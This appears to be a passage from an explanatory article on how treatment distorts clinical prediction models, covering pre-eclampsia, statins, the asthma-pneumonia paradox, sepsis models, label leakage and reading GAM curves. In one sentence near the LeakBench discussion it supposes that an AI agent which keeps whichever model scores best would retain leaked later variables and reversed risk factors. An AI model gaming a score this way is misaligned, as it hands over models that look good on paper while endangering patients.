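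Cheong-See and her colleagues convened a panel of experts to discuss remedies for the treatment paradox while preparing their own model, PREP, for women who develop pre-eclampsia before 34 weeks of pregnancy. *Prediction of complications in early-onset pre-eclampsia (PREP)* (Thangaratinam, Allotey and colleagues, 2017), the finished study, included antihypertensives and magnesium sulphate as predictors and counted delivery before 34 weeks as a bad outcome. Systolic blood pressure stayed in both versions of the model, and higher pressure raised the predicted risk.

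That result does not prove that treatment had been hiding the effect of blood pressure in fullPIERS. Of the 633 women in PREP who had a bad outcome by discharge, 580 had delivered before 34 weeks. The model therefore largely predicts early delivery, and doctors may deliver a woman early because her blood pressure is high. The treatment weights need similar caution. In the version that predicts outcomes up to discharge, treatment with magnesium sulphate multiplies the predicted odds of a bad outcome by about 3.5, presumably because doctors gave it to the sickest women.

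The same version may contain a reversed risk factor. One existing medical condition multiplies the odds of a bad outcome by 0.72, and two or more multiply them by 0.56. These conditions include long-standing high blood pressure, kidney disease and diabetes. Doctors may have monitored women with these conditions more closely, or diagnosed their pre-eclampsia at a milder stage. Counting early delivery as an outcome probably doesn't fully explain the result. Montgomery-Csobán, Kavanagh and colleagues (2024), in *Machine learning-enabled maternal risk assessment for women with pre-eclampsia (the PIERS-ML model)*, pooled data on 8,843 women and counted only deaths and severe illness among the mothers. Long-standing high blood pressure was still less common among women who had a bad outcome (13.4%) than among the rest (16.9%), though this comparison doesn't adjust for other differences between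 the groups.

Thangaratinam and colleagues warn that a woman's predicted risk may be low because of the care she receives, and that doctors should not use PREP to choose treatments or decide when to deliver. Yet they also suggest that women with low predictions could stay out of specialist hospitals or have their check-ups as outpatients. If close monitoring helped keep such women safe, these decisions could remove some of the care that made their predicted risk low.

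In other obstetric models, treatment may even reverse the apparent effect of a risk factor. *The treatment paradox* gives the example of fever during labour, which can lead to a dangerous build-up of acid in the baby's blood but also prompts doctors to perform a caesarean section. In a model that ignores the caesareans, fever can appear to protect the baby.

### Statins and ten years of follow-up

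Complications of pre-eclampsia often develop within days, but models of cardiovascular risk typically look ten years ahead, and treatment can change a lot in that time. Pajouheshnia and colleagues cite a study that tested an American risk model in an Asian population between 1998 and 2007. Over that period, the proportion of people taking statins rose from 9.7% to 63.7%, and the proportion taking antihypertensives from 59.9% to 82.4%.

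Suppose, for illustration, that statins reduce everyone's risk by a quarter. Figures from the start of such a study can then be misleading. With 9.7% of people on statins, the formula for risk under current care gives an observed risk of 10.7% for a group whose untreated risk is 11%, so a developer could reasonably ignore the treatment. With 63.7% on statins, the observed risk would be 9.2%. The true figure would lie somewhere in between, since people start statins at different times. If doctors use the model to offer statins above a threshold of 10%, they may leave this whole group untreated. A treatment of this strength cannot make a risk factor appear protective if that factor raises untreated risk by more than a third, so in models of this kind a reviewer should expect risks that are somewhat too low more often than risk factors that appear protective.

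Leaving out people who already take the drug does not solve the problem, because people who take no medication at the start may begin the following year. The same objection applies to a 1998 article that Pajouheshnia and colleagues quote, in which Wilson and colleagues justified leaving treatment out of their heart disease model because the model was for people not on medication.

To find out how often researchers had considered such changes, Pajouheshnia and colleagues reviewed 302 articles on models of cardiovascular risk in the general population. The articles covered developing new models, testing existing ones and assessing the value of adding predictors.

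| What the article reported about treatment | Articles (of 302) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 91 (30%) |
| Specific information about its use | 146 (48%) |
| Information about more than one treatment | 78 (26%) |
| Changes in medication during follow-up | 3 (1%) |

Of the 124 articles that developed a new model, 43 gave information about treatment at the start of the study and only two reported changes in medication afterwards. Fifty-four included treatment as a predictor, but none of them modelled changes during follow-up. None of the 146 articles that tested an existing model reported changes in treatment during follow-up. Across the whole review, 80 articles counted a treatment as part of the outcome, usually an operation such as reopening blocked arteries. Counting operations this way doesn't account for people who start taking tablets.

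These counts reflect only what researchers wrote about treatment, and some may have known more. The search also ended in June 2013. Reporting had been improving by then, since 83% of the articles from 2009 onwards mentioned treatment in some way, compared with 56% of the earlier ones. But Pajouheshnia and colleagues looked at three newer models in use in 2017, including QRISK3, and found that none accounted for drop-in. They suspected that other fields of medicine paid even less attention to treatment.

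### What else could explain the asthma pattern

A timeline of the pneumonia records shows several points at which asthma could have come to look protective. The physicians' explanation combined two of them. Patients with asthma may have sought help sooner, and hospitals may have treated them more aggressively. Early arrival comes before the prediction and could explain the good outcomes in two ways. These patients may have done well because treatment began early, in which case they still needed the treatment. But some may have come in with mild infections that other people would have waited out at home.

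Doctors may also have admitted some patients only because they had asthma. In an invented example, 1,000 people with asthma and 1,000 without it develop pneumonia. In each group, half the cases are mild and half are severe. Asthma raises the risk of death in both mild and severe cases, and admission to hospital does not change that risk. Doctors admit everyone with asthma. Among the others, they admit all the severe cases but only a fifth of the mild ones.

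| | With asthma | Without asthma |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of death, mild case | 3% | 2% |
| Risk of death, severe case | 18% | 14% |
| Death rate among all patients | 10.5% | 8% |
| Patients admitted | 1,000 | 600 |
| Death rate among admitted patients | 10.5% | 12% |

Among inpatients, asthma now appears to lower the risk of death, even though treatment has saved nobody. If the records distinguished mild from severe cases, a model could compare patients of similar severity, and asthma would raise the predicted risk in both groups. The MediQual records included signs of severity, so selection could explain the pattern only if doctors responded to differences that the records missed. That is possible, because the records do not reliably show a patient's condition on arrival.

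The dataset included only patients whose principal diagnosis was pneumonia, which could also have made asthma look less dangerous. If a patient with pneumonia died during a severe asthma attack, the hospital might have recorded asthma as the principal diagnosis, and the death would not appear in the data. Gaps in patients' histories could have had a similar effect. Someone who arrives too ill to speak cannot mention having asthma. If the staff then recorded no asthma, some deaths of asthma patients would be counted among patients without asthma.

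The illness may also differ in patients with asthma. A milder infection may set off severe breathing trouble in them, and doctors may diagnose them with pneumonia more readily. If this fully explained the low predicted risk, the prediction would be correct even for patients at home. The physicians' view that asthma is a serious danger in pneumonia is a reason to doubt this explanation, but the MediQual records alone cannot rule it out.

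Each explanation predicts something that suitable data could confirm or contradict.

| Explanation | What one would expect to find | Data needed |
|---|---|---|
| More intensive hospital care | Asthma patients received faster or stronger treatment than others who were equally ill on arrival | condition on arrival; times and doses of treatment |
| Earlier arrival | The advantage shrinks among patients who waited equally long | date of first symptoms; time of arrival |
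| Admission of milder cases | The advantage disappears when the data include patients sent home | everyone diagnosed with pneumonia; deaths at home |
| Asthma deaths under another diagnosis | The advantage shrinks when patients with any diagnosis of pneumonia count | all recorded diagnoses |
| Missing histories | Older records show asthma in patients whose hospital chart does not mention it | records from before the illness |
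| A milder illness | The advantage remains after all these checks | cause of the infection; X-rays; lung tests |

These comparisons would be informative but not conclusive, since several explanations may be partly true. An asthma patient may arrive early, enter hospital with a mild infection and still receive faster treatment than other patients. The PORT cohort included outpatients, so it could have helped with the question of admission, but researchers would have to look at deaths separately from intensive care, and there may be too few deaths among people with asthma.

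Studies that measured how ill patients were before treatment and followed the people whom doctors sent home would help most in judging whether treatment explains the low death rate among asthma patients. Death rates from other hospitals or later decades would not be enough by themselves. If asthma patients elsewhere also died less often of pneumonia, the pattern would be less likely to be peculiar to the MediQual records, but those patients may also have arrived early and received prompt care.

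Adding outpatients to the data would correct the pattern if it arose from admitting milder cases, but not if it arose from better treatment, because the asthma patients in hospital would still have survived because of that treatment. Until someone has the data to separate these explanations, a low predicted risk is not a reason to send asthma patients home.

### Questions for a reviewer

A reviewer can put these questions to the developers of any clinical prediction model:

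- At what moment will doctors use the model, and do any of the predictors come from after that moment?
- Which patients who face the same decision are missing from the data, and who or what kept them out?
- Which treatments lower the risk of the outcome, and which of them will doctors use the model to decide on?
- How many patients were already receiving each treatment at the moment of prediction, and how many started or stopped before the outcome?
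- Why did doctors treat those patients, and which predictors changed a patient's chance of treatment?
- Does an empty field mean that the patient did not receive the treatment, or that nobody recorded it?
- Does the outcome include a decision by doctors, such as an operation, an early delivery or a transfer to intensive care?
- Will future patients receive the same background care as the patients in the data?

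## Why good test scores do not reveal the error

Developers usually judge a model by its scores on the test data. These scores can show that a model has memorised quirks of its training data, but not that it has reversed a risk factor, because doctors treated the test patients in the same way as the training patients. If prompt care kept asthma patients in the training data alive, it did the same for those in the test data, so a model scores better when it counts asthma as protective.

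The Pittsburgh project's test data had this weakness, because the random split put patients from the same hospitals and the same eighteen months into both the training and test sets. Caruana and colleagues later used the same split to compare five kinds of model. Logistic regression had the lowest AUC on the test patients (0.843), and a GA2M, which adds up one curve for each characteristic and a few curves for pairs of characteristics, had the highest (0.857). The GA2M nevertheless counted asthma as protective.

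### Accuracy, AUC and calibration in the invented example

In the invented hospital, 65 of the 1,000 asthma patients and 765 of the 9,000 others die. If nobody received intensive care, 200 of the asthma patients and 900 of the others would die. Suppose two models use asthma as their only predictor. The current-care model predicts a risk of death of 6.5% with asthma and 8.5% without it, and the untreated-risk model predicts 20% and 10%.

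Accuracy is the share of patients whose outcome a model predicts correctly when a cut-off turns its probabilities into yes-or-no predictions. With a cut-off of 50%, both models predict that everyone will survive, and both are right about 9,170 of the 10,000 patients, or 91.7%. Their accuracy would also be equal, at 89%, if it were measured against untreated outcomes. Lowering the cut-off to 15% would make the untreated-risk model label the asthma patients as likely to die, but its accuracy on untreated outcomes would fall to 83%, because it would identify 200 more deaths and raise 800 false alarms. Accuracy could reveal the error only if it were measured against untreated outcomes and weighted so that a missed death counted more than four times as much as a false alarm.

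For the AUC under current care, the 830 patients who died and the 9,170 who survived make 7,611,100 pairs. The current-care model ranks a pair correctly if the patient who died did not have asthma and the survivor did. That is true of 765 × 935 = 715,275 pairs. The opposite is true of 65 × 8,235 = 535,275 pairs, which the model ranks wrongly. In the remaining 6,360,550 pairs the two patients have the same predicted risk, and each tie counts as half:

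AUC = (715,275 + 6,360,550/2)/7,611,100 ≈ 0.512

The untreated-risk model ranks the same pairs the other way round and gets 0.488, slightly worse than random guessing.

If nobody received intensive care, there would be 1,100 deaths and 8,900 survivors, or 9,790,000 pairs. The untreated-risk model would rank 200 × 8,100 = 1,620,000 of them correctly and 900 × 800 = 720,000 wrongly, with 7,450,000 ties:

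AUC = (1,620,000 + 7,450,000/2)/9,790,000 ≈ 0.546

The current-care model would have an AUC of 0.454. The error can therefore show up in the AUC, but only if the AUC is calculated from outcomes that the hospital's records do not contain for the patients it treated. All four figures are close to 0.5 because asthma alone is a weak predictor of death. In a model with dozens of predictors, changing the asthma weight would probably affect the AUC even less, so a developer might not notice the difference in either direction.

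The current-care model's advantage is even clearer on calibration, since its predictions match the deaths in both groups. Checking the asthma patients separately is normally a good precaution, but here it only confirms that the model is perfectly calibrated to current care. The untreated-risk model predicts 200 deaths among the asthma patients, about three times the number recorded, so an evaluator might conclude that it overestimates the danger of asthma.

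| | Current-care model | Untreated-risk model |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on observed outcomes, 50% cut-off | 91.7% | 91.7% |
| AUC on observed outcomes | 0.512 | 0.488 |
| AUC on untreated outcomes | 0.454 | 0.546 |
| Deaths predicted, with 830 observed | 830 | 1,100 |
| Deaths predicted, with 1,100 if untreated | 830 | 1,100 |

To detect the error, a calibration check would need untreated outcomes for the asthma patients separately, not just the total for all patients. If a developer multiplied both of the current-care model's predictions by 1.325, the model would correctly predict a total of 1,100 untreated deaths, but it would predict only 86 among the asthma patients instead of 200.

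### Why a correct model appears to overestimate risk

The untreated-risk model would fail an ordinary test even though its predictions are right. In *Accounting for treatment use when validating a prognostic model*, Pajouheshnia, Peelen and colleagues (2017) measured how large this effect can be. They used simulated patients, which let them know what would have happened to each one without treatment.

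The simulation first generated 1,000 untreated patients, about 20% of whom had the outcome, and fitted a logistic regression model with two predictors. It then generated another 1,000 patients in the same way, gave some of them a treatment that lowered their risk, and tested the model on this second group. It repeated this process 10,000 times for each of 15 scenarios, which differed in how many patients received treatment, how well the treatment worked and how the simulated doctors chose whom to treat. In the default scenario, half the patients received a treatment that halved their odds of the outcome, and patients at higher risk were more likely to receive it.

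The calibration ratio is the number of observed outcomes divided by the number the model predicted. A ratio of 1 means the two agree, and a ratio below 1 means the model seems to overestimate risk. On untreated patients, the ratio was about 1.00 in every scenario and the AUC was 0.67 in most. The table gives results on partly treated patients, first with treatment ignored and then after a correction called inverse probability weighting.

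| How patients received treatment | Ratio, treatment ignored | AUC, treatment ignored | Ratio, weighted | AUC, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half of patients, at random | 0.79 | 0.66 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| Half, more often those at higher risk | 0.76 | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.66 |
| The same, with a treatment that works better at higher risk | 0.69 | 0.59 | 1.00 | 0.66 |
| Half, including nearly everyone with a risk above 18% | 0.72 | 0.59 | 0.98 | 0.57 |
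| Three-quarters, with a treatment that cuts the odds by 70% | 0.49 | 0.61 | 1.00 | 0.66 |
| Half, partly because of a strong risk factor missing from the data | 0.76 | 0.61 | 0.38 | 0.57 |

Ignoring treatment made the model seem to overestimate risk in every scenario. With the strongest and most common treatment, only about half the predicted outcomes occurred, because treatment had prevented the rest. The AUC hardly changed when treatment was random, but it fell when the simulated doctors treated mainly patients at high risk, because treatment brought their risks closer to everyone else's. In the last row, the AUC on untreated patients was only 0.62 because the model lacked an important predictor.

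An evaluator who sees such a ratio may want to recalibrate the model by adjusting its predictions to match the observed outcomes. Pajouheshnia and colleagues advise against this because it also hides any real faults in the model. Re-estimating the weights as well can do more harm. Refitting the untreated-risk model to the invented hospital's records would change its predictions from 20% and 10% to 6.5% and 8.5%, and asthma would appear to lower risk.

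Inverse probability weighting is meant to show what would have happened if nobody had been treated, using only the patients who went without treatment. In the invented example, 100 asthma patients did not receive intensive care. An asthma patient had a 10% chance of going without it, so each of these patients counts as ten. The 7,200 untreated patients without asthma had an 80% chance, so each counts as 1.25. The weighted data then represent 1,000 asthma patients with 200 deaths and 9,000 others with 900 deaths, as if nobody had received intensive care. The untreated-risk model's AUC of 0.546 is calculated from these data. Leaving out the treated patients without weighting the rest would give an AUC of about 0.507, because so few asthma patients remain.

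The correction works here because the invented doctors chose patients for intensive care at random within each group. If they had chosen the sickest asthma patients, the 100 who went without would have been unusually healthy, and counting each of them ten times would not have made up for the missing severe cases. The resulting error can be large, as in the last row of the simulation, where the weighted ratio of 0.38 suggests that a well-calibrated model overestimated risk by a factor of more than two and a half. Weighting also fails if nearly everyone above some level of risk receives treatment, since few or no untreated patients remain to represent them. The MediQual test data could not have supported any such correction for the admission decision in Pittsburgh, because every patient in them had been admitted.

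The simulation shows that ordinary test data can make a correct model of untreated risk look badly calibrated, so a developer choosing between models may reject that model. The simulation used a simple model and a single treatment given once, so its figures do not indicate how far scores shift in real hospitals. It also did not test a model with a reversed risk factor.

### Testing at another hospital

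Developers often test a model at a hospital that contributed no training data. This test, called external validation, can reveal a reversed risk factor only if the other hospital treats its patients differently. In the next table, the invented current-care model is tested at hospitals with the same mix of patients and the same effect of intensive care. Every hospital gives intensive care to 20% of the patients without asthma, but the hospitals differ in how many asthma patients receive it.

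| Asthma patients given intensive care | Asthma deaths predicted | Asthma deaths observed | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90%, as in the original hospital | 65 | 65 | 0.512 |
| 80% | 65 | 80 | 0.503 |
| 20% | 65 | 170 | 0.455 |

The error is obvious at the hospital that treats 20% of both groups, where nearly three times as many asthma patients die as the model predicted. At the hospital that treats 80% of the asthma patients, the model still ranks patients slightly better than chance, and an evaluator would probably attribute the 15 extra deaths to sicker patients.

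Adding more hospitals does not help if they all treat patients with the condition in the same way. The MediQual records came from 78 hospitals, and doctors at most of them probably considered asthma dangerous in patients with pneumonia. A developer should therefore compare how often each hospital gives the target treatment to patients with and without the condition. If these rates are similar across hospitals, a good external result is no evidence against a reversed risk factor.

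A bad result at a new hospital also needs careful interpretation, because it may only reflect a difference in background treatment. Pajouheshnia and colleagues say evaluators need not remove such a difference. If the developer responds by refitting the model on that hospital's records, the new predictions will reflect how that hospital treats its patients.

### When treatment orders are predictors

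Unlike the models described so far, some models include information about treatment, because they use drug orders or laboratory tests as predictors. Their test scores can be too high for a related reason. A doctor who orders antibiotics and a blood culture already suspects a serious infection, so a model can predict the infection from those orders. Such predictions may be right, which raises the test score, but they come too late to alert anyone.

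*Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) examined this problem in the Epic Sepsis Model, a widely used model from the health-record software company Epic Systems. The model uses a form of logistic regression to predict sepsis, in which an infection damages the body's organs. It updates a score from 0 to 100 every 20 minutes, and its predictors include antibiotics. The researchers collected its scores for 77,582 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital between 2018 and 2020. Sepsis occurred in 3,766 of them (4.9%).

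For each stay, the team took the highest score the model had given by each of three moments: discharge, the moment the patient met the formal criteria for sepsis, and the moment a clinician first ordered antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a test for lactate, which builds up in severe infection. In 85% of the stays with sepsis, at least one of these orders came before the patient met the criteria.

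| Scores counted | AUC | Sepsis cases flagged | Flagged stays that had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Until the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Until the first order suggesting sepsis | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

Before clinicians acted, the model ranked patients no better than chance. Only 5% of the stays it flagged involved sepsis, about the same share as among all stays. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that external validations of this model found AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83. The Michigan figures cover that whole range at a single hospital, depending only on which of the model's scores the evaluation includes.

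The fall from 0.62 to 0.47 does not measure how much the model relied on clinicians' orders, because an earlier cutoff also leaves the model with less information of every kind. A typical sepsis patient's record held 22 laboratory and medication orders at the time of the first suspicious order, compared with 79 when the patient met the criteria. Kamran and colleagues therefore built a simpler model from vital signs, nursing scores, demographic details and past visits, without any orders. Its AUC fell by 0.09, from 0.60 to 0.51, compared with a fall of 0.15 for the Epic model. This rough comparison suggests that perhaps 0.06 of the Epic model's drop came from relying on clinicians' behaviour.

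Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested it on 227,091 encounters in four US health systems in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. They write that it addressed earlier concerns about the model's methods, including the use of antibiotics as predictors. The AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92 when they counted scores up to the time patients met the sepsis criteria. It fell only slightly, to between 0.80 and 0.90, when they stopped counting at the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture. Among the cases the model caught, its alert came before the clinicians' first order by a median of 1.4 to 7.1 hours, depending on the health system.

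This is good evidence that a sepsis model need not depend on clinicians' orders. But treatment also affects the outcome in this study, because the definition of sepsis required a culture and at least two doses of antibiotics. A patient with untreated sepsis would count as not having had it, and an alert for that patient would count as a false alarm. The model's alerts were also live during the study and may have prompted some of the orders that made a case count as sepsis. Wong and colleagues acknowledge both problems and point out that the proportion of patients with sepsis did not change after the new version arrived, and that the hospitals had already been using alerts from the old one.

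When a patient meets such criteria may be a poor guide to when they need help. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment* describes a survey in which 153 clinicians at three medical centres read vignettes based on eight real cases. On average, they would have started antibiotics 7.0 hours before the patient met the criteria. A model that gives a warning three hours before the patient meets the criteria could still be four hours late in these clinicians' judgement.

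### Information recorded after the prediction

Scores rise further if a model uses information that nobody has at the time of prediction. US hospitals finalise diagnosis codes after a patient leaves, mainly for billing. In *Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage*, Ramadan, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained three kinds of model to predict death in hospital from these codes alone. They used 422,534 admissions from MIMIC-IV, a public database of records from a hospital in Boston. The models' AUCs were between 0.971 and 0.976, higher than those of published models that had far more information about the same hospital's patients.

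The most useful codes included brain death, palliative care and an instruction not to resuscitate, all of which describe a death that has happened or that staff already expect. One of the models also relied considerably on a code for a superficial injury to the cornea. Ramadan and colleagues suggest that clinicians record such minor problems when a patient is fairly stable, so even a harmless diagnosis can reflect how staff view the patient.

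The team then reviewed 100 frequently cited prediction studies that had used MIMIC-IV or the version before it. Of the 92 that predicted an outcome within the same admission, 37 (40.2%) used diagnosis codes from that admission, which the database's documentation warns against. The review covers one family of public datasets, so the proportion may differ in studies of private hospital records.

The same weakness matters when AI agents build the models. *LeakBench* (2026) is a set of tasks for auditing agents that develop clinical prediction models, including whether they use variables from after the moment of prediction. To show how much this could raise a score, it cites an analysis in which the area under the precision-recall curve rose from 0.242 with information available at admission to 0.444 with later information added. The area is larger when a model finds more of the patients who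 have the outcome and raises fewer false alarms. An agent that keeps whichever model scores best would tend to keep both these later variables and reversed risk factors.

Developers can prevent this kind of leakage by using only what was in the record at the time of prediction. Ramadan and colleagues recommend using the time the system stored each item, since other dates in a record can be misleading. The data will still reflect clinicians' judgement, because, as Yang, Jiao and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut*, a test order may be in the record before the prediction and still exist only because a doctor was worried. They cite a study of about 42.9 million hospitalisations by Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues, in which models used only administrative details and what the care team had done. Without laboratory results, vital signs or notes, these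 models came close to the published results of models that used full records.

Yang and colleagues propose that developers find out why each important predictor is recorded, and test the model on the period before clinicians first showed suspicion. Their article is a viewpoint and does not test the proposal on data. They regard the effect of treatment on the outcome as a separate, causal problem, which these checks do not solve. A history of asthma would pass both checks, since it is usually recorded before the patient develops pneumonia and does not depend on what the doctor suspects that day.

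## Reading the model for reversed risk factors

A model with the asthma error can score better than one without it, so a reviewer has to check directly how asthma affects the model's predictions. In logistic regression this takes seconds, because asthma has a single weight. But a single weight can only make the log-odds rise or fall in a straight line, which is a poor fit for some measurements, such as body temperature in pneumonia, where both very low and very high values are dangerous. A generalized additive model (GAM) can fit such patterns and still lets a reader see what each characteristic contributes.

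### How developers build a GAM

A GAM has the same form as logistic regression, with a curve in place of each weight:

log(p/(1 − p)) = b₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ)

If x₁ is age, f₁ gives the number of points that each age adds to the log-odds. Logistic regression is the special case in which every f is a straight line. A GA2M adds terms of the form fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ) for selected pairs of characteristics. Developers plot these terms as heat maps, where the colour at each spot shows the points for one combination of values. According to *Neural Basis Models for Interpretability* (2022), the graphs of a GAM describe exactly how it computes a prediction. Anyone could calculate a patient's predicted log-odds by reading one number off each graph and adding the numbers to b₀.

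Statisticians originally fitted the curves with splines, which are smooth curves made of short joined pieces. Caruana and colleagues used boosted trees instead. A shallow decision tree divides patients at one or a few cut-offs, such as age 67, and gives each group a small correction to its predicted log-odds. The program starts with the same prediction for everyone, fits a tree to the errors, adds the tree's correction, and repeats this many times. Each tree uses only one characteristic, so adding up all the age trees gives the age curve, which has many small steps.

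The order in which the program adds trees affects which characteristics have a visible effect in the model. The explainable boosting machine (EBM), a GAM in the free software package InterpretML, goes through the characteristics in turn, so each can help account for the remaining errors. Chang, Tan and colleagues (2020), in *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?*, compared it with a version that always chose the most useful characteristic next. That version tends to give little or no weight to a characteristic if a stronger, correlated one carries the same information. A minor characteristic such as asthma is therefore more likely to have a visible effect of its own in the EBM.

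Developers use bagging to get error bars. They repeatedly fit the whole model to random samples of the training patients, in which some patients appear more than once and others not at all. Caruana and colleagues fitted the model to 100 such samples and averaged the results. Their error bars extend one standard deviation of the 100 curves in each direction. Wide bars often mean that few patients had values in that range.

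To build a GA2M, the program first builds the best GAM it can, then ranks all possible pairs of characteristics by how well they account for the remaining errors. The pneumonia data have 46 characteristics, which make 1,035 pairs. Caruana and colleagues kept ten, a number they chose by repeatedly holding back part of the training data and checking predictions on it. One of the ten pairs is age and cancer. Among patients without cancer, predicted risk rises with age, but among those with cancer it is highest for the youngest.

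Developers shift each curve so that its average over the training patients is zero. Points above zero then raise a patient's predicted risk, and points below zero lower it, compared with the overall death rate in b₀. In the pneumonia model, the age curve is about −0.27 for patients under 50 and +0.35 at age 86. If b₀ is −2.2 (a risk of 10%) and the other terms add up to zero, the predicted risk is 7.8% for a patient under 50 and 13.6% for one aged 86.

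### What the pneumonia curves revealed

In the 2015 comparison by Caruana and colleagues, the GA2M had an AUC of 0.857 and logistic regression had 0.843. Most of that difference came from the single-feature curves, since a GAM without pairwise terms had an AUC of 0.854. Random forests and another kind of boosted tree, both hard to read, had AUCs of 0.846 and 0.849.

The asthma error was easy to spot among the model's 56 graphs, which also included similar terms for chronic lung disease and chest pain that the original project had missed. Caruana wrote in 2017 that the original neural network had probably learned such patterns too, but nobody knew because the rule learner had produced no rules about them. (His examples there were chest pain and heart disease, not chronic lung disease.) The discovery of the two extra terms is the best evidence that reading a model can reveal more than a chance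 discovery does, since the 1990s team had physicians, several kinds of model and the same records. Caruana and colleagues suspected that these terms also reflected earlier and more aggressive care, and proposed to remove or change them if further investigation confirmed this.

The heart-rate curve also looked odd, but for the simpler reason that the records coded normal rates as zero. Caruana and colleagues found that 91% of patients had a recorded rate of zero and nobody had a rate between 40 and 120. The age curve has small jumps at 67 and 86. The researchers wondered whether the first reflected retirement and changes in health insurance, and the second a different attitude among doctors to patients over 85, but they could not rule out an artefact.

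A reviewer can read every graph in a model with 56 terms, but not in one with thousands. The same paper describes a GA2M with more than 4,000 terms that predicts whether patients will return to hospital within 30 days of discharge. In that model, a few recent outpatient visits raise the predicted risk, but 100 to 200 visits in a year lower it. Many patients with that many visits come in once or twice a week for dialysis, and Caruana and colleagues attribute their low risk to this regular care. A reviewer who sorts the terms by overall importance could miss such a pattern, because few patients have that many visits. It helps to sort the terms for one patient at a time. If a patient has a dangerous condition, the reviewer can check whether it is among the terms that most lower that patient's predicted risk.

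Lengerich, Caruana and colleagues (2025) later quantified the three terms in *The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice*. The next table shows their figures converted to log-odds and applied to a patient whose risk would otherwise be 11%.

| History | Change in odds of death | Change in log-odds | Predicted risk instead of 11% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest pain | more than 30% lower | below −0.36 | below 8.0% |
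| Asthma | 20% lower | −0.22 | 9.0% |
| Chronic lung disease | 18% lower | −0.20 | 9.2% |

Lengerich and colleagues found that these effects did not depend on the kind of model they fitted, so a quirk of one algorithm probably doesn't explain them. But they used the same inpatients from 1987 and 1988, so their results don't show that the pattern exists elsewhere or settle why it arose.

### Jumps and peaks as signs of treatment

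Most of the article by Lengerich and colleagues is about measurements, such as blood pressure, rather than conditions that a patient either has or lacks. Doctors often start a treatment when a measurement crosses a round number. A patient's untreated risk is unlikely to change abruptly at that number, so an abrupt change in the observed death rate suggests that care changes there. The researchers look for two signs of this in the curves of a GAM, a jump and a peak followed by a fall. In the fall, patients with worse values die less often than patients with moderately bad ones.

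They simulated how each arises by combining four assumptions about the effect of treatment with two about how closely doctors keep to a cut-off. The table gives a simpler, invented example, in which the untreated risk rises steadily with the result of a blood test and treatment cuts that risk by three quarters. Doctors treat everyone with a result of 5 or more under the strict policy, while the share they treat rises gradually with the result under the loose one.

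| Test result | Untreated risk | Observed risk, strict policy | Share treated, loose policy | Observed risk, loose policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6% | 6% | 0% | 6% |
| 4 | 8% | 8% | 20% | 6.8% |
| 5 | 10% | 2.5% | 50% | 6.3% |
| 6 | 12% | 3% | 80% | 4.8% |
| 7 | 14% | 3.5% | 90% | 4.6% |
| 8 | 16% | 4% | 90% | 5.2% |

Under the strict policy, the observed death rate drops suddenly at a result of 5, while under the loose one it reaches a low peak at 4 and then declines. Under either policy, a model that learns from the observed deaths predicts a lower risk for a patient with a result of 7 than for a patient with a result of 4.

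The pneumonia records contain both signs. Risk rises sharply when systolic blood pressure falls below 80. For blood urea nitrogen, a waste product that builds up when the kidneys fail, risk climbs steeply between 30 and 40 mg/dL and then stays level up to 80. The change at 40 is sharper for men than for women, which Lengerich and colleagues interpret as evidence that doctors followed a threshold more closely when treating men. For creatinine, another waste product cleared by the kidneys, risk is lowest near the normal level of 1 mg/dL, peaks at about 3.5 and then declines. Patients above 5 mg/dL had a lower risk after adjustment for other characteristics, although such levels mean the kidneys are failing badly.

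### Testing a curve for jumps and peaks

Judging hundreds of curves by eye is tedious, so Lengerich and colleagues devised a statistical test for each sign. Both tests start from the step function that boosted trees produce, with steps at t₁, t₂, t₃, … and heights y₁, y₂, y₃, ….

To test for a jump at step tⱼ, the program makes a copy of the curve and replaces the part between tⱼ₋₁ and tⱼ₊₁ with a straight line from yⱼ₋₁ to yⱼ₊₁. The rest of the curve and the other terms of the model stay the same. The program then compares how well the two versions fit the recorded outcomes:

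T = log P(Y | f) − log P(Y | f*)

Here f is the original curve, f* is the smoothed copy, and P(Y | f) is the probability that the model with curve f assigns to the observed deaths and survivals. A positive T is evidence for the jump.

Suppose 1,000 patients lie just below a cut-off, of whom 100 died, and another 1,000 lie just above it, of whom 25 died. The original curve gives the two groups risks of 10% and 2.5%, and the smoothed copy gives them 8% and 4.5%. For the original curve, the log probability of the outcomes is

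100 log 0.1 + 900 log 0.9 + 25 log 0.025 + 975 log 0.975 ≈ −442

The same sum for the smoothed copy is about −450, so T is about 8. This means the recorded outcomes are roughly 3,000 times as probable under the model with the jump as under the smoothed copy. Repeating the calculation on resampled patients gives a confidence interval for T. Ideally, developers should use patients they kept out of the fitting, because boosting places its steps to fit the training patients.

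The test for a peak uses the slope of the curve around each step:

sⱼ = (yⱼ₊₁ − yⱼ₋₁)/(tⱼ₊₁ − tⱼ₋₁)

(The published formula has yⱼ − 1 in place of yⱼ₋₁, apparently a misprint.) The program discards slopes of zero, keeps only the signs of the others, and uses a standard method called changepoint detection to look for places where the sign changes. For the loose policy in the invented example, the slopes at test results of 4, 5, 6 and 7 have the signs plus, minus, minus and plus. The change from plus to minus marks the peak, and the change back to plus marks a trough. Lengerich and colleagues ignore troughs because they usually mark the healthy range of a measurement. Four signs are far too few for a confident answer, but a real curve has many more steps. As before, resampling indicates how certain the change is.

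These tests could not have found the asthma error. A patient either has asthma or does not, so the asthma graph has only two levels and no shape to test. The tests also miss the effects of weaker treatments. If the treatment in the invented example cut risk by only a quarter, the observed risk under the loose policy would rise smoothly from 6% to 12.4%. A model would then understate the risk of the sickest patients, whose untreated risk is 16%, but its graph would show no jump or peak.

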